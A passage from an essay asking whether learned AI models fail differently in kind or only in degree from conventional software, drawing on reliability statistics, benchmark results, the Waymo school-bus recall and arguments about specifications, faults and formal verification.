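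Engineers also know who wrote the software and how, which Littlewood and Strigini accept as evidence, but only weak evidence. If a development method has succeeded on all of n earlier projects, the same kind of reasoning gives a chance of (n + 1) / (n + 2) that it will succeed on the next. Eight successes out of eight give 90%, far below the confidence that a one-in-a-billion requirement calls for. Mathematical proofs can contain errors, and they apply to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining all these kinds of evidence helps, but Littlewood and Strigini think it still falls short of the required confidence.

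Some engineers reject the idea of a failure rate for software. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, so methods designed for random breakdowns are unsuitable and distract people from the design errors that cause the failures. Butler and Finelli agree that a program is either correct or incorrect with respect to its specification, but they point out that its failures are unpredictable because its inputs arrive unpredictably. This seems right, and it is compatible with Khlaaf's objection, since a failure rate helps an airline decide whether a risk is acceptable even though it doesn't help an engineer find the fault.

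*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, though the standard also recognises that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

### Failure rates in service

A system can be much more reliable than anyone could prove in advance. The evidence for this comes from years of use and is usually incomplete.

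One of the better figures comes from the A330 and A340, which had one known accident in 28 million flight hours caused by a spike that got through the angle-of-attack filter. A single event is a weak basis for a rate, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about one accident in a billion hours to one in 5 million. The estimate also covers only one fault in one part of the flight control system.

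In 2022, the fatality risk for aviation as a whole was 0.11 per million jet flights, which the National Academies equate to one person flying every day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. The figure covers every cause, so software can account for only part of it. But it leaves out failures that killed nobody, such as the dives on Qantas flight 72 and software errors from which pilots recovered. It therefore shows roughly how safe flying is, but not how often aircraft software fails.

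Researchers can also count the airworthiness directives that concern software and divide by the hours flown. Such a count would include the 787's generator counter, which is not known to have failed in service. It would miss faults that nobody has found and those that manufacturers fix without an order from the regulator. Because directives record faults, the count also would not show how often each fault caused a failure.

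According to Littlewood and Strigini, the Bell system's telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes of downtime a year until the AT&T failure of January 1990. Before then, separate machines had mostly separate problems, so their good record gave little information about a fault that could spread through all of them in an afternoon.

Software with a low failure rate can therefore still have a long list of accidents. The expected number of failures is the rate multiplied by the amount of use. At one failure in 10 million hours, a single machine would run for over 1,000 years on average before failing, but a million machines would have about two failures a day. An average rate also doesn't show whether failures happen together, as they did on the computers running CrowdStrike's software.

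Averages also hide differences between users. The University of Chicago's Therac-20 blew fuses mainly when new students were training on it, so a yearly average would have been a poor guide to the failure rate in any particular week.

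## How learned models fail on ordinary inputs

Engineers usually try to remove every failure region from conventional software before releasing it, whereas developers release a learned model knowing that some remain. They have normally measured the model's error rate on in-distribution inputs, meaning inputs like those used to train and test it, and that rate is rarely zero.

### Why fitting to examples leaves errors

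Suppose a vet wants a program that tells cats from dogs by weight alone. A developer collects 500 animals of each kind and writes a program that answers "dog" whenever the weight is above a cut-off. A training procedure then finds the cut-off by trying a value, counting the mistakes, and moving the value in whichever direction reduces them. With invented numbers, the counts might be:

| Cut-off | Cats labelled "dog" | Dogs labelled "cat" | Total mistakes |
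|---|---|---|---|
| 5 kg | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| 6 kg | 35 | 50 | 85 |
| 7 kg | 10 | 95 | 105 |

Training sets the cut-off at 6 kg, which gives the right answer for 915 of the 1,000 animals. The model labels a 6.5 kg cat "dog", although the code has no bug and 6 kg is the best cut-off available. Some cats are heavier than some dogs, so any cut-off will mislabel some animals.

A model that classifies photographs has millions of parameters instead of one and makes far fewer mistakes, but developers fit it in much the same way. Some photographs are too blurred to classify reliably, some examples carry the wrong label, and some breeds hardly appear in the training set. Adding parameters until the model fits every example doesn't solve the problem, because even a program that stored the weights and labels of all 1,000 animals could misclassify the next one. Developers therefore test a model on examples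 they kept out of training.

*From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) calls failure "inherent" in learned systems for this reason. Developers expect errors even when everyone has done the job properly, though whether each error also counts as a fault is a separate question.

A model that reads the addresses on routine letters with 99% accuracy misreads 10,000 in every million. At that error rate, a system with NATS's workload would get about 80 flight plans wrong every day. The student-written programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed about 700 times per million inputs, though on a very different task.

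In the National Academies' *Making machine learning safer in high stakes settings*, George Pappas, who chaired its committee on safety-critical systems, says that machine-learning researchers may be happy with 95% or 97% accuracy, while engineers of safety-critical systems want an error rate of 10^−9. Going from 99% accuracy to that rate would mean removing all but one in ten million of the errors. The comparison overstates the gap a little, because one wrong prediction need not make the whole system fail. A car's camera takes many pictures a second, and missing a pedestrian in one of them may do no harm.

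### Facts that follow no pattern

Language models also make errors because some facts can't be worked out from similar ones. A model can work out the plural of an unfamiliar noun from the plurals of other nouns, but not a stranger's birthday from other people's birthdays.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a lower bound on how often a language model generates false facts if it is calibrated, which roughly means that the probabilities it assigns match how often things are true. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound is close to the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. That share indicates how many facts are missing from the data. For example, if many people's birthdays appear only once in a collection of old newspapers, many others probably never appeared at all.

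*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the argument to other kinds of error. In its example, if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a base model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the data contains no errors. A base model is one that has been through only the first, largest stage of training.

The bound is limited in scope. The 2023 analysis found no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear more than once in the training data, such as the titles of well-known books, or about systematic matters such as arithmetic. It also suggests that later training may reduce the errors the bound does cover. A model that answers "I don't know" when asked for a birthday avoids inventing a date but leaves the question unanswered.

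*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) builds on an earlier proof that every language model gives false answers on infinitely many inputs. It proves that the probability of a false answer can still be made negligible with enough good training data. An infinite set of inputs can have a tiny total probability, just as a program can have many failure regions that users almost never enter. This result is compatible with the lower bound, which shrinks as fewer facts appear only once in the training data. In practice, there probably isn't enough good data on most people's birthdays.

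### Which inputs a model gets wrong

An accuracy figure does not show which inputs a model gets wrong. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of a driverless train whose obstacle detector is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently misses wheelchair users. If one person in 10,000 in the test pictures uses a wheelchair, a detector that misses all of them and nobody else scores 99.99%. Training does little to correct this, because learning to recognise wheelchair users would raise the score by only a hundredth of a percentage point.

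Bennaceur and colleagues found failures of this sort in a simulated car that used a learned model to detect pedestrians and a hand-coded controller to apply the brakes. They used a program to generate traffic scenes with different pedestrians, clothing, crossing directions and weather, and looked for scenes in which the car failed to brake properly. Some of the failures involved children, who looked small to the camera, and others involved people crossing from left to right. The researchers separated these from failures in conditions the car was never meant to handle, such as extreme fog, which they took as a sign that the limits on the car's use needed tightening. Nobody could reasonably exclude children from a car's operating domain. The search was designed to find failures, so it doesn't show how common they are.

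Models also make mistakes by relying on shortcuts, features that predict the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. *Planning for Mistakes* mentions image models that mistook dogs in snow for wolves and failed to recognise cows on a beach, because they used the background to identify the animal. Early chess programs trained on grandmasters' games reportedly learned to associate giving away the queen with winning, since grandmasters mostly do it when they are about to win.

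Ordinary testing can easily miss a shortcut. Suppose that 95% of a collection's wolf pictures show snow and 5% of its dog pictures do. A model that relies only on snow is right 95% of the time on both the training pictures and test pictures from the same collection. But it mistakes every dog in snow for a wolf, so it would be wrong about every picture a husky's owner takes of the dog in snow.

A second model, trained on the same pictures, might rely on the shape of the ears and muzzle and also be right 95% of the time. Researchers call it underspecification when several rules fit the data equally well. An incidental factor, such as the random numbers used to start training, can then determine which rule the model learns. The two models disagree about the husky, but their test scores give the developer no reason to prefer either one. Two models that each make 10,000 errors on the same million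 inputs could disagree on as many as 20,000 of them.

Models trained on the same data tend to make similar mistakes, as *Planning for Mistakes* notes, because they pick up the same misleading correlations. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) tested models from different companies on clicking the right point in an image. When GPT-6.1 clicked on a wrong point, a second run of the same model chose that point too in 83% of cases, but a different model did so in only 39%. The corresponding shares were 64% and 29% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and 73% and 48% for Gemini 3.8. If the models' errors were unrelated, two different models would seldom pick the same wrong point. Some inputs seem to be hard for all of them, as some were for the 27 program versions in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

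### Humanity's First Exam

Some recent tests are designed to find errors on questions that almost anyone would expect a good model to answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

The Google researchers wrote each original question to test a single basic skill, such as counting or following an instruction. They kept a question only if it was easy to explain, needed no expertise and would make a model's failure look absurd. At least one of five models available in the spring of 2026 also had to fail it at least once in four tries. Each original question became a family of four similar ones, and the final exam has 544 questions in 136 families.

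Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, explains the main scoring rule. A model passes a family only if it answers all four questions correctly on all four attempts, which makes 16 right answers. The five best models did much worse by this rule than on a single try:

| Measure | Five best models |
|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly on a single try | 96% to 98% |
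| Families solved at least once in several tries | 100% |
| Families with all 16 answers right | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The middle row shows that these models could solve every family, but they didn't do so every time. The weakest of the 18 models got all 16 answers right in only 18.6% of families.

Like famous accidents, the questions are a selected sample. The researchers discarded any question that all five of their trial models answered correctly every time, so the error rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions. The exam also doesn't show that people are more accurate than the best models. Faisal reports that the human raters who checked the original questions averaged 90.8% on a single attempt.

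Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. The main types, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, were misjudging a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Pictures accompanied 316 of the 544 questions (58%), which partly explains the share of visual errors. Even so, the figures imply that the models were wrong at least about twice as often on questions with pictures as on those without. Letting a model reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

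*TuringSpace* (2026) found similar mistakes when it tested models on interactive visual puzzles of the kind websites use to keep out automated programs. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Perception errors made up 57% of the failures analysed, and the most common of these was misjudging depth in a flat picture. The failure rates are weak evidence of how often models fail on ordinary pictures, because the puzzles are designed to stop machines.

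### The same task more than once

A small error rate matters much more when a model has to be right repeatedly. If a model gets each step of a five-step job right 97% of the time, and the errors are independent, it will get all five steps right about 86% of the time (0.97^5 ≈ 0.86).

That happens to be close to the average in Humanity's First Exam, but Kelly and colleagues calculated their figure differently. They counted the families that a model actually answered correctly, and they required 16 right answers instead of five. If errors were independent, a model that was right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of the families (0.97^16). The five best models averaged 85.8%, so their errors must have been concentrated in certain families.

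*ReliabilityBench* (2026) likewise warns that the formula for independent errors often doesn't match real runs. Two imaginary models show how much this matters. Each answers 100 questions five times, and each is right 97% of the time:

- The first has a 3% chance of error on every question, so it gets about 86 of the questions right all five times.
- The second always fails the same three questions and never fails the others, so it gets 97 right all five times.

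The second model is easier to use once its users know which three questions it gets wrong. The first might fail on any question, but it will usually answer correctly if asked again. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore sorts tasks into those that a system solves every time, sometimes or never.

Real models seem to be a mixture of the two. *From Seeing to Reporting* asked models to list the objects in an image. In its object-detection tests, 76% to 99% of the objects the models missed were missed in every repeated run, so these errors were nearly as systematic as the Ariane 5 overflow.

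Agents, models that carry out tasks using software tools, are less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two sets. One set has 165 assignments that involve browsing the web and handling files, and the other has 26 customer-service tasks, such as changing a booking or issuing a refund. The customer-service set originally had 50 tasks, but 24 were excluded because they contained mistakes such as wrong answer keys.

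Consistency was measured as the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs in which a model succeeded at a task. Five successes out of five score 1, four score 0.36, and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the score measures consistency, not success.

All the models scored low on consistency. Agents often solved a task on some attempts and failed it on others. Over two years of new releases, accuracy rose considerably, but a combined measure of reliability improved only slightly. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because a larger model can approach a task in more ways. A model that always fails the hard tasks also counts as consistent, which may explain part of the result.

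The wording of a request also affected performance. The researchers gave each agent five rewordings of every task, much as one customer might write "cancel my subscription" and another "end my plan". Some models did noticeably worse on the rewordings. Most models coped well when the researchers made some of the agents' tools fail, though that might seem the harder test.

The newest models in that study were GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the scores may not hold for models released since. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) includes some later ones. It gave 13 agents three attempts at each of a set of multi-stage analytical tasks and counted how often they made every decision correctly on all three. Consistency depended on the kind of task as well as the model. On tasks labelled "stop", GPT-6 Astra solved each task either on all three attempts or on none. On tasks labelled "divert", 11 of the 13 agents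 never solved a task on all three attempts, and the best did so on only 11% of tasks. An overall average would hide the results for the "divert" tasks, just as it hides those for wheelchair users.

### Driverless cars and stopped school buses

Deployed systems also encounter situations that nobody selected for a benchmark. In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns off the lights and retracts the arm. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped for such buses but drove on too early.

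The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo explained the cause that December (NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). Its software included features to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes calculated that the car might be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off to clear the way.

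These features existed before the trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. The release changed how the system predicted what other road users were about to do, and afterwards the system sometimes wrongly classified itself as being in the way. As with AT&T's exchanges, an update to one part of a system made an older part harmful.

Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September and installed a correction in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. The filing, like the accident reports, can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

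Nothing in the filing suggests that the cars had left their stated operating conditions, and a bus picking up children is an ordinary sight on an American street, so the failure was well inside the apparent operating domain. The taxis had no driver who could have seen the mistake coming, and a car that pulled away gave no warning. Waymo's engineers found the fault while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses.

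It is harder to say whether a learned model was to blame. The prediction method was probably learned, because people can't easily write rules for what other drivers will do, but the filing doesn't specify the method. The correction stopped the system from prioritizing clearing the way over staying put, which sounds more like a change to a rule. The case is good evidence that a system with learned parts can fail in a routine situation, but weaker evidence about which part failed.

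A Waymo car passed another school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, after the correction. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes clear weather, daylight and a dry road. This time the car did signal its uncertainty. It stopped and sent a query to a human assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

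### The operating domain of a general-purpose model

The NTSB explains that a system at Waymo's level of automation does all the driving, but only in restricted areas or conditions. Waymo can list the streets, speeds and kinds of weather in which its cars are supposed to work.

A general-purpose model accepts almost any text or picture, and users keep asking it new things. The thermostat in the first section had two relevant inputs, so its permitted conditions could be drawn as a square on a graph. Nobody has a comparable set of measurements for describing questions. A rule such as "no pictures with more than ten objects" may not separate the questions a model can answer from those it can't, because the models in Humanity's First Exam could solve one question in a family and fail another that was almost the same.

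The idea of an in-distribution input doesn't help much either. A developer who trained a model on photographs of cats and dogs can say that a photograph of a horse is out of distribution. But a large language model's training data covers so many subjects that nearly every question resembles something in it, and users usually can't inspect the data to see how closely.

Bennaceur and colleagues describe the operating domain of learned systems in general as open-ended, and consider it unrealistic to specify it completely in advance. For their simulated car, they could still decide that extreme fog was outside the domain and a child was within it. If a chatbot miscounts coffee mugs, there is usually no written condition for deciding whether the input was within its domain.

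Users therefore have to judge for themselves what the model can do, and they judge it as they would a person. If it can help to prove a new theorem, they assume it can count mugs. Kelly and colleagues use the term "jagged frontier" for the failure of this reasoning, since a model may manage very complex tasks and fail trivial ones. The apparent operating domain of a general-purpose model thus includes nearly everything that people find easy, whether or not the model does it reliably.

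A company can narrow the domain by building a product for one purpose, such as handling refunds. This limits the subjects that come up, but customers still choose their own words. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording alone could turn a success into a failure.

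## Specification, fault and proof: arguments that the difference is one of kind

Conventional programs and learned models both fail on inputs that their users would call ordinary. Learned models often fail at much higher rates, but that is a difference in degree. For the difference to be one of kind, conventional programs must have, or at least be able to have, a property that no learned model could have, however good it became. This is a demanding claim because a single learned model with that property would refute it.

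The three main candidates for such a property are a specification that determines whether each output is right, faults that an engineer can locate, and the possibility of having no faults.

### Whether a wrong answer breaks a specification

Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, makes the argument about specifications in the textbook *Machine Learning in Production*. The first of his two examples is a function that takes a date and returns the next day's date. Its specification defines the right answer for every valid date, so nobody would accept a version that got only 99% of dates right. A single wrong answer is a bug, even if the programmers decide not to fix it.

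The other function takes a scan and some facts about a patient and predicts whether the patient has cancer. The developers use machine learning because nobody can write down rules for which scans show cancer. They expect some wrong predictions and don't reject the model because of one. Kästner therefore advises against the term "model bug" and prefers to ask whether the model fits its purpose well enough to be useful.

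Engineers verify a program by checking it against its specification, and validate it by checking whether it meets people's needs. Kästner sees judging a learned model as validation. He compares training a model to working out requirements, because both infer general rules from particular examples of what people want. On this view, the trained model is itself a kind of specification, and developers still have to check whether it meets people's needs.

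Conventional software has the same problem. The thermostat that let a pipe freeze while a fire burned in the hall met its specification, and so did the Ariane 5 guidance unit when it shut down. Both were failures of validation. Engineers can also check conventional code against a written specification, and the code sometimes violates it, as when software for Mars Climate Orbiter used the wrong unit.

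Kästner has also questioned whether missing specifications are as fundamentally new a problem as they seem. In *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, he, Kang and Apel write that software engineers routinely work with weak or wrong specifications and that machine learning "may push us further", which describes a difference in degree.

Shaw agrees that conventional software depends heavily on things nobody has written down, and gives an example that Leveson described forty years ago. A computer controlled a chemical reactor by adding small amounts of a catalyst. The written requirement was that the computer should leave all controlled variables as they were if a fault occurred, but this didn't settle what the program should do. The systems engineers used "controlled variables" to mean the temperature and pressure in the reactor, while the programmers took the term to mean the values that the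 program set, such as the position of the catalyst valve. A fault occurred just after the computer had opened the valve, and the reactor overheated.

Shaw nevertheless holds that the statistical basis of language models is "of a different kind" from the uncertainty in older systems, which comes from the physical equipment or from variations in the input. A language model's answers are themselves predictions, so Shaw thinks engineers can make only probabilistic claims about them. She cites the safety researcher Philip Koopman, who argues that machine learning breaks the V-model, a standard scheme that pairs each level of specification with a level of tests.

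Kästner points out, though, that most trained models give the same output whenever they receive the same input. The uncertainty then comes from not knowing which inputs will arrive, as it does for a conventional program. Developers usually have a language model choose its words partly at random, but they can switch that off.

Shaw's distinction survives only in the reasons for trusting an answer to a new input. Anyone can use the rules of the calendar to work out what the date function should return for 28 February 2071, then read the code to check whether it does. The main reason to trust the cancer model on a new scan is that it did well on similar ones.

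The lack of a specification also seems to come from the task more than from the method. A hand-written cancer detector would have no rule for judging its answer to each scan either. A network trained to find the next date would have the same complete specification as the hand-written function, and its first wrong date would be a bug, as is a chatbot's mistake in adding two numbers. These examples refute the strict claim, but it remains a good rule of thumb, because people mostly use machine learning for tasks whose rules they can't write down.

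### A fault that an engineer can point to

Investigators of the Ariane 5 failure could point to one unprotected conversion, and AECL corrected the Therac-25 fault found after Yakima by storing a constant instead of adding 1. When an image model mistakes a husky for a wolf, the answer depends on millions of parameters, and nobody can single out one as wrong.

Much of this contrast comes from size. Suppose a developer trains a tiny network to decide when the thermostat's boiler should run. The network takes the hall temperature T and makes three calculations, in which "max" means the larger of two numbers:

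a = max(0, 20 − T)

b = max(0, T − 18)

score = a − b − 1

The boiler runs if the score is above zero. The specification requires it to run whenever the hall is below 19 °C. At 15 °C the score is 5 − 0 − 1 = 4, so the boiler runs. At 18.8 °C the score is 1.2 − 0.8 − 1 = −0.6, so the boiler stays off when it should be on. Real networks contain many units like a and b, and training sets the numbers inside them.

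A patient reader can find the fault by noticing that the 18 in the second line should be 19. Although the number came from training, the fault is as easy to point to as the one on Ariane 5. In a network with millions of such numbers, each may affect the network's answers for many pictures, and an engineer learns very little by reading them one by one.

Deleting b from the boiler network would also correct it, so even here two engineers could disagree about which part was at fault. The dispute over Ariane 5 was similar, because several changes would have saved the launcher.

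Sometimes every part of a conventional system works as specified but the combination does not. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a telephone with call waiting and call forwarding. Each feature works properly alone, but the two conflict when a second call arrives on a busy line. The same article describes a set of three learned models that captioned a picture of a "diaper cake", a stack of nappies arranged like a cake, as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". One model detected a blender that wasn't there, another wrote the sentence, and a third chose it from the alternatives. None of them did its job perfectly or made up for the others' mistakes, so the failure could not be clearly attributed to any one model.

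*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) draws on accident research for the general lesson that an accident can happen when no component has failed, and may have no single root cause. A case in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) comes close to this. In February 2005 an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines because the tanks supplying them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It generated the right commands for the pumps, but a known defect kept it from sending them. A separate device could warn of low fuel, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored it unless both fuel computers had failed. The crew landed safely at Amsterdam.

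Littlewood and Rushby use the case to show that software can meet its requirements while the aircraft is in danger. But they can still identify a fault in the requirements, which were wrong about what made a fuel computer healthy. Such a fault is harder to find than a wrong line of code, but engineers can read the requirement and argue about it.

Learned models can have faults of this sort too. Kroll and colleagues cite a model that US healthcare providers used to choose patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of each patient's care as a stand-in for how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on healthcare than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. The fault was the developers' choice of what to predict, so nobody had to search the model's parameters to find it.

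That leaves errors such as a miscounted coffee mug, for which engineers usually can't name a wrong number, rule or instruction. Such errors are much rarer in hand-written programs. But the boiler network shows that training alone doesn't make a fault impossible to locate, so this is a difference in degree, though a large one.

### Programs that may contain no faults

Any system with a constant chance of failing on each use will fail eventually. If it fails once in a million uses on average, its chance of surviving 10 million uses is (1 − 0.000001)^10,000,000, or about 0.005%. A program with no design faults will never have a failure caused by its design, however long it runs. If engineers are 99% sure that a program has no design faults, they can be at least 99% sure that it will get through 10 million uses, or any other number, without such a failure.

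Littlewood and Rushby call a program "perfect" if it will never have a critical failure, and "possibly perfect" if it is simple enough, and engineers have analysed it thoroughly enough, for a claim of perfection to be believable. They avoid "correct" because engineers judge correctness against detailed requirements, which may be wrong.

The idea came from the safety assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, which had two separate systems for shutting down the reactor. The main one ran about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was faultless, so the requirement allowed at most one failure in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and far simpler, so engineers might reasonably have claimed that its design had no faults.

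Let p_A be the chance that the complex system, A, fails when someone needs it, and let p_B be the chance that the simple system, B, contains any fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby show that

chance that both fail ≤ p_A × p_B

The argument has three steps:

1. The reactor is in danger only if both systems fail on the same demand. A perfect B never fails, so B must be imperfect.
2. Assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does. The chance that both fail is then the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
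3. Whether B contains a fault is a fixed fact about B, so it gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied.

Engineers can't multiply the failure rates of two ordinary programs in this way. Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs.

A mistake that affects both systems, such as a misunderstanding of what the reactor needs, would defeat the argument. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for the chance of such a mistake:

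chance that both fail ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest cautious values of 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for p_A and 1 in 100 for p_B, which give a total of 2 in 100,000. If better engineering reduced p_A and p_B to 1 in 10,000 each, their product would be 1,000 times smaller, but the total would only halve because C would stay the same. Further work on the programs would then barely reduce the total unless the engineers also became surer that they had understood the problem.

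The definition of possible perfection doesn't depend on how a program was made, though the property looks like the best candidate for a difference in kind, since developers release most learned models knowing that they will make errors. If the developer changes the 18 in the boiler network to 19, the network will run the boiler at exactly the specified temperatures, and it will be perfect for that task if the specification is right.

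The weight cut-off in the previous section could never separate cats from dogs perfectly, but neither could a hand-written rule that used only weight, because here too the task makes perfect accuracy impossible.

Perfection may be too strict a standard even for conventional systems. In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues work instead with a "quasi-perfect" system, which makes perfection somewhat more a matter of degree.

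### What people have proved about code and about networks

Testing alone can't make engineers 99% sure that a program is perfect, because even a million successful runs can miss a rare fault. Formal verification instead proves mathematically that a program matches its specification for every input the proof covers. *Machine Learning in Production* (2024 version) calls this the strongest form of assurance, but says it is expensive and rare outside a few critical pieces of software, such as parts of operating systems and spacecraft controls.

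Proofs of working software have since become more practical. In a June presentation, Lean (2026), the project behind a language for computer-checked proofs, describes SampCert, a program that adds random noise to statistics so that nobody can use them to learn about one person. Such protection is easy to get wrong, and an earlier attack had defeated it by exploiting how computers handle fractions. SampCert comes with more than 12,000 lines of proof, and Amazon uses it in a commercial service. AI agents can now write such proofs too, as they did for lean-zip, a data-compression program.

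People can also prove things about networks, because a trained network is a fixed formula. For the boiler network with its original fault, an engineer can take a whole range of temperatures at once and calculate the lowest and highest score it could produce:

| Hall temperature | a | b | Score | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −10 to 18 °C | 2 to 30 | 0 | 1 to 29 | The boiler always runs, as specified |
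| 18 to 19 °C | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | −1 to 1 | Undecided, so split the range |
| 18 to 18.4 °C | 1.6 to 2 | 0 to 0.4 | 0.2 to 1 | The boiler always runs, as specified |
| 18.6 to 19 °C | 1 to 1.4 | 0.6 to 1 | −1 to −0.2 | The boiler never runs, contrary to the specification |

The first row covers infinitely many temperatures, which no amount of testing could do. The last row shows a failure region, and splitting the remaining range further would locate its edge at 18.5 °C.

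Larger networks are much harder to analyse. Each unit like a or b is either zero or above zero, so a network with 300 such units has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 2 × 10^90. Verification programs can rule out many combinations at once, but size remains a central problem. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest that compares such programs by speed and by how well they handle larger problems.

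The contest uses a standard format for specifications, so learned models can have them, at least for particular properties. A common one is that small changes to an input should not change the answer. For a photograph of a child, an engineer might try to prove that the network still detects a pedestrian if every pixel becomes up to 1% brighter or darker. That property is easy to write as a set of inequalities, but "the network detects every child" can't be written that way because nobody can define in terms of pixels which pictures show a child. A faster verification program wouldn't help, because it would still have no exact statement to prove.

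Conventional programs have a real advantage here, but a proof covers less than people might expect. The programmers could have proved that the reactor program left its valve alone after a fault, and the reactor would still have overheated, because the proof would have confirmed only that the code did what they thought the requirement meant.

Lean-zip shows what else a proof can leave out. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes testing the program by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. According to *Formally Verified Code* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026), 105 million runs found two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered. One came from a missing specification and could let an attacker disable the program. The other was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs and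 that the proof assumed to be correct. The runs found no bugs in the proved code, which is good evidence that the proof was worth having.

The program that checks proofs can also contain faults. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that made Lean accept a bogus few-line proof of the theorem. Anthropic's genuine proof had taken 13 million lines. Lean's developers have fixed the bug, which did not make any existing proof wrong.

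Kästner links conventional programming with deduction, which reasons from rules to particular cases, and machine learning with induction, which infers rules from cases. But engineers need both kinds of reasoning to argue that a conventional system is safe. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, want every step of such an argument to be deductive if possible, but they accept that its premises will be "reasonable or plausible" and not certain. Even after deducing that the code matches the specification, an engineer still has to judge from experience whether the specification matches the world.

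### Whether AI risks are new

Official guidance in the United States leaves open whether AI risks differ from those of traditional software in kind or in degree. NIST, the government's standards institute, published a framework for managing AI risks in January 2023. An appendix lists 14 risks that are "new or increased" compared with those of traditional software, without separating the new from the increased. In the introduction, NIST calls AI risks "in many ways unique".

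About half of the entries are comparisons. For example, AI systems are more opaque and may need more frequent maintenance, and it is harder to predict how large pre-trained models will fail. Two sound more absolute because they mention an "inability". One is an inability to document AI work to the standard expected of traditional software, except in the simplest cases. The other is an inability to predict or detect side effects "beyond statistical measures", which is close to Shaw's argument.

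Some of the listed risks also have close parallels in conventional software. NIST warns that training data may become out of date, much as the base dates in GPS receivers did. It also warns that changes during training may fundamentally alter how a system performs, as AT&T's 1989 software update did to a telephone network. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI reported that policy experts wanted NIST to update its existing frameworks before creating new ones.

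Kroll and colleagues reject the assumption that AI is "a completely novel or alien technology" for which people must reinvent safety. They argue that disasters have repeatedly grown out of poor communication, commercial pressure and misplaced confidence, and that companies developing AI have the same weaknesses. One of their examples is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing told regulators that a new subsystem's good record in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence of its safety. But the subsystem differed in important ways on the 737 MAX, pilots were not told about the differences, and fatal accidents followed. The Ariane 5 project had similarly relied on its software's record on Ariane 4, and a company could make the same mistake with a model that had done well on a benchmark.

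This is a strong argument against treating AI accidents as a wholly new subject. It does not show that a network and a hand-written program are alike as components, but Kroll and colleagues don't need it to, because they analyse the whole system, whatever its parts. NIST can therefore be right that learned components are harder to test, even if the accidents involving them happen in familiar ways.

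How well an existing safety method carries over to learned systems depends on whether it requires a specification. The V-model requires a written statement of what each component should do, so it works badly for a learned cancer detector, which is hard to specify this way. A rule about who may disconnect a faulty system doesn't require a specification, and it would have been as useful at Knight Capital as it would be for a learned trading model.

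## Reproducing, detecting and repairing failures in code and in models

Even a difference in degree could matter a lot to the people who maintain these systems. When a program or a model gives a wrong result, they have to reproduce it, find out how many other results are wrong, and fix the system without breaking anything else. People often assume this is routine for code and nearly hopeless for a learned model.

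### Faults that disappear on a second try

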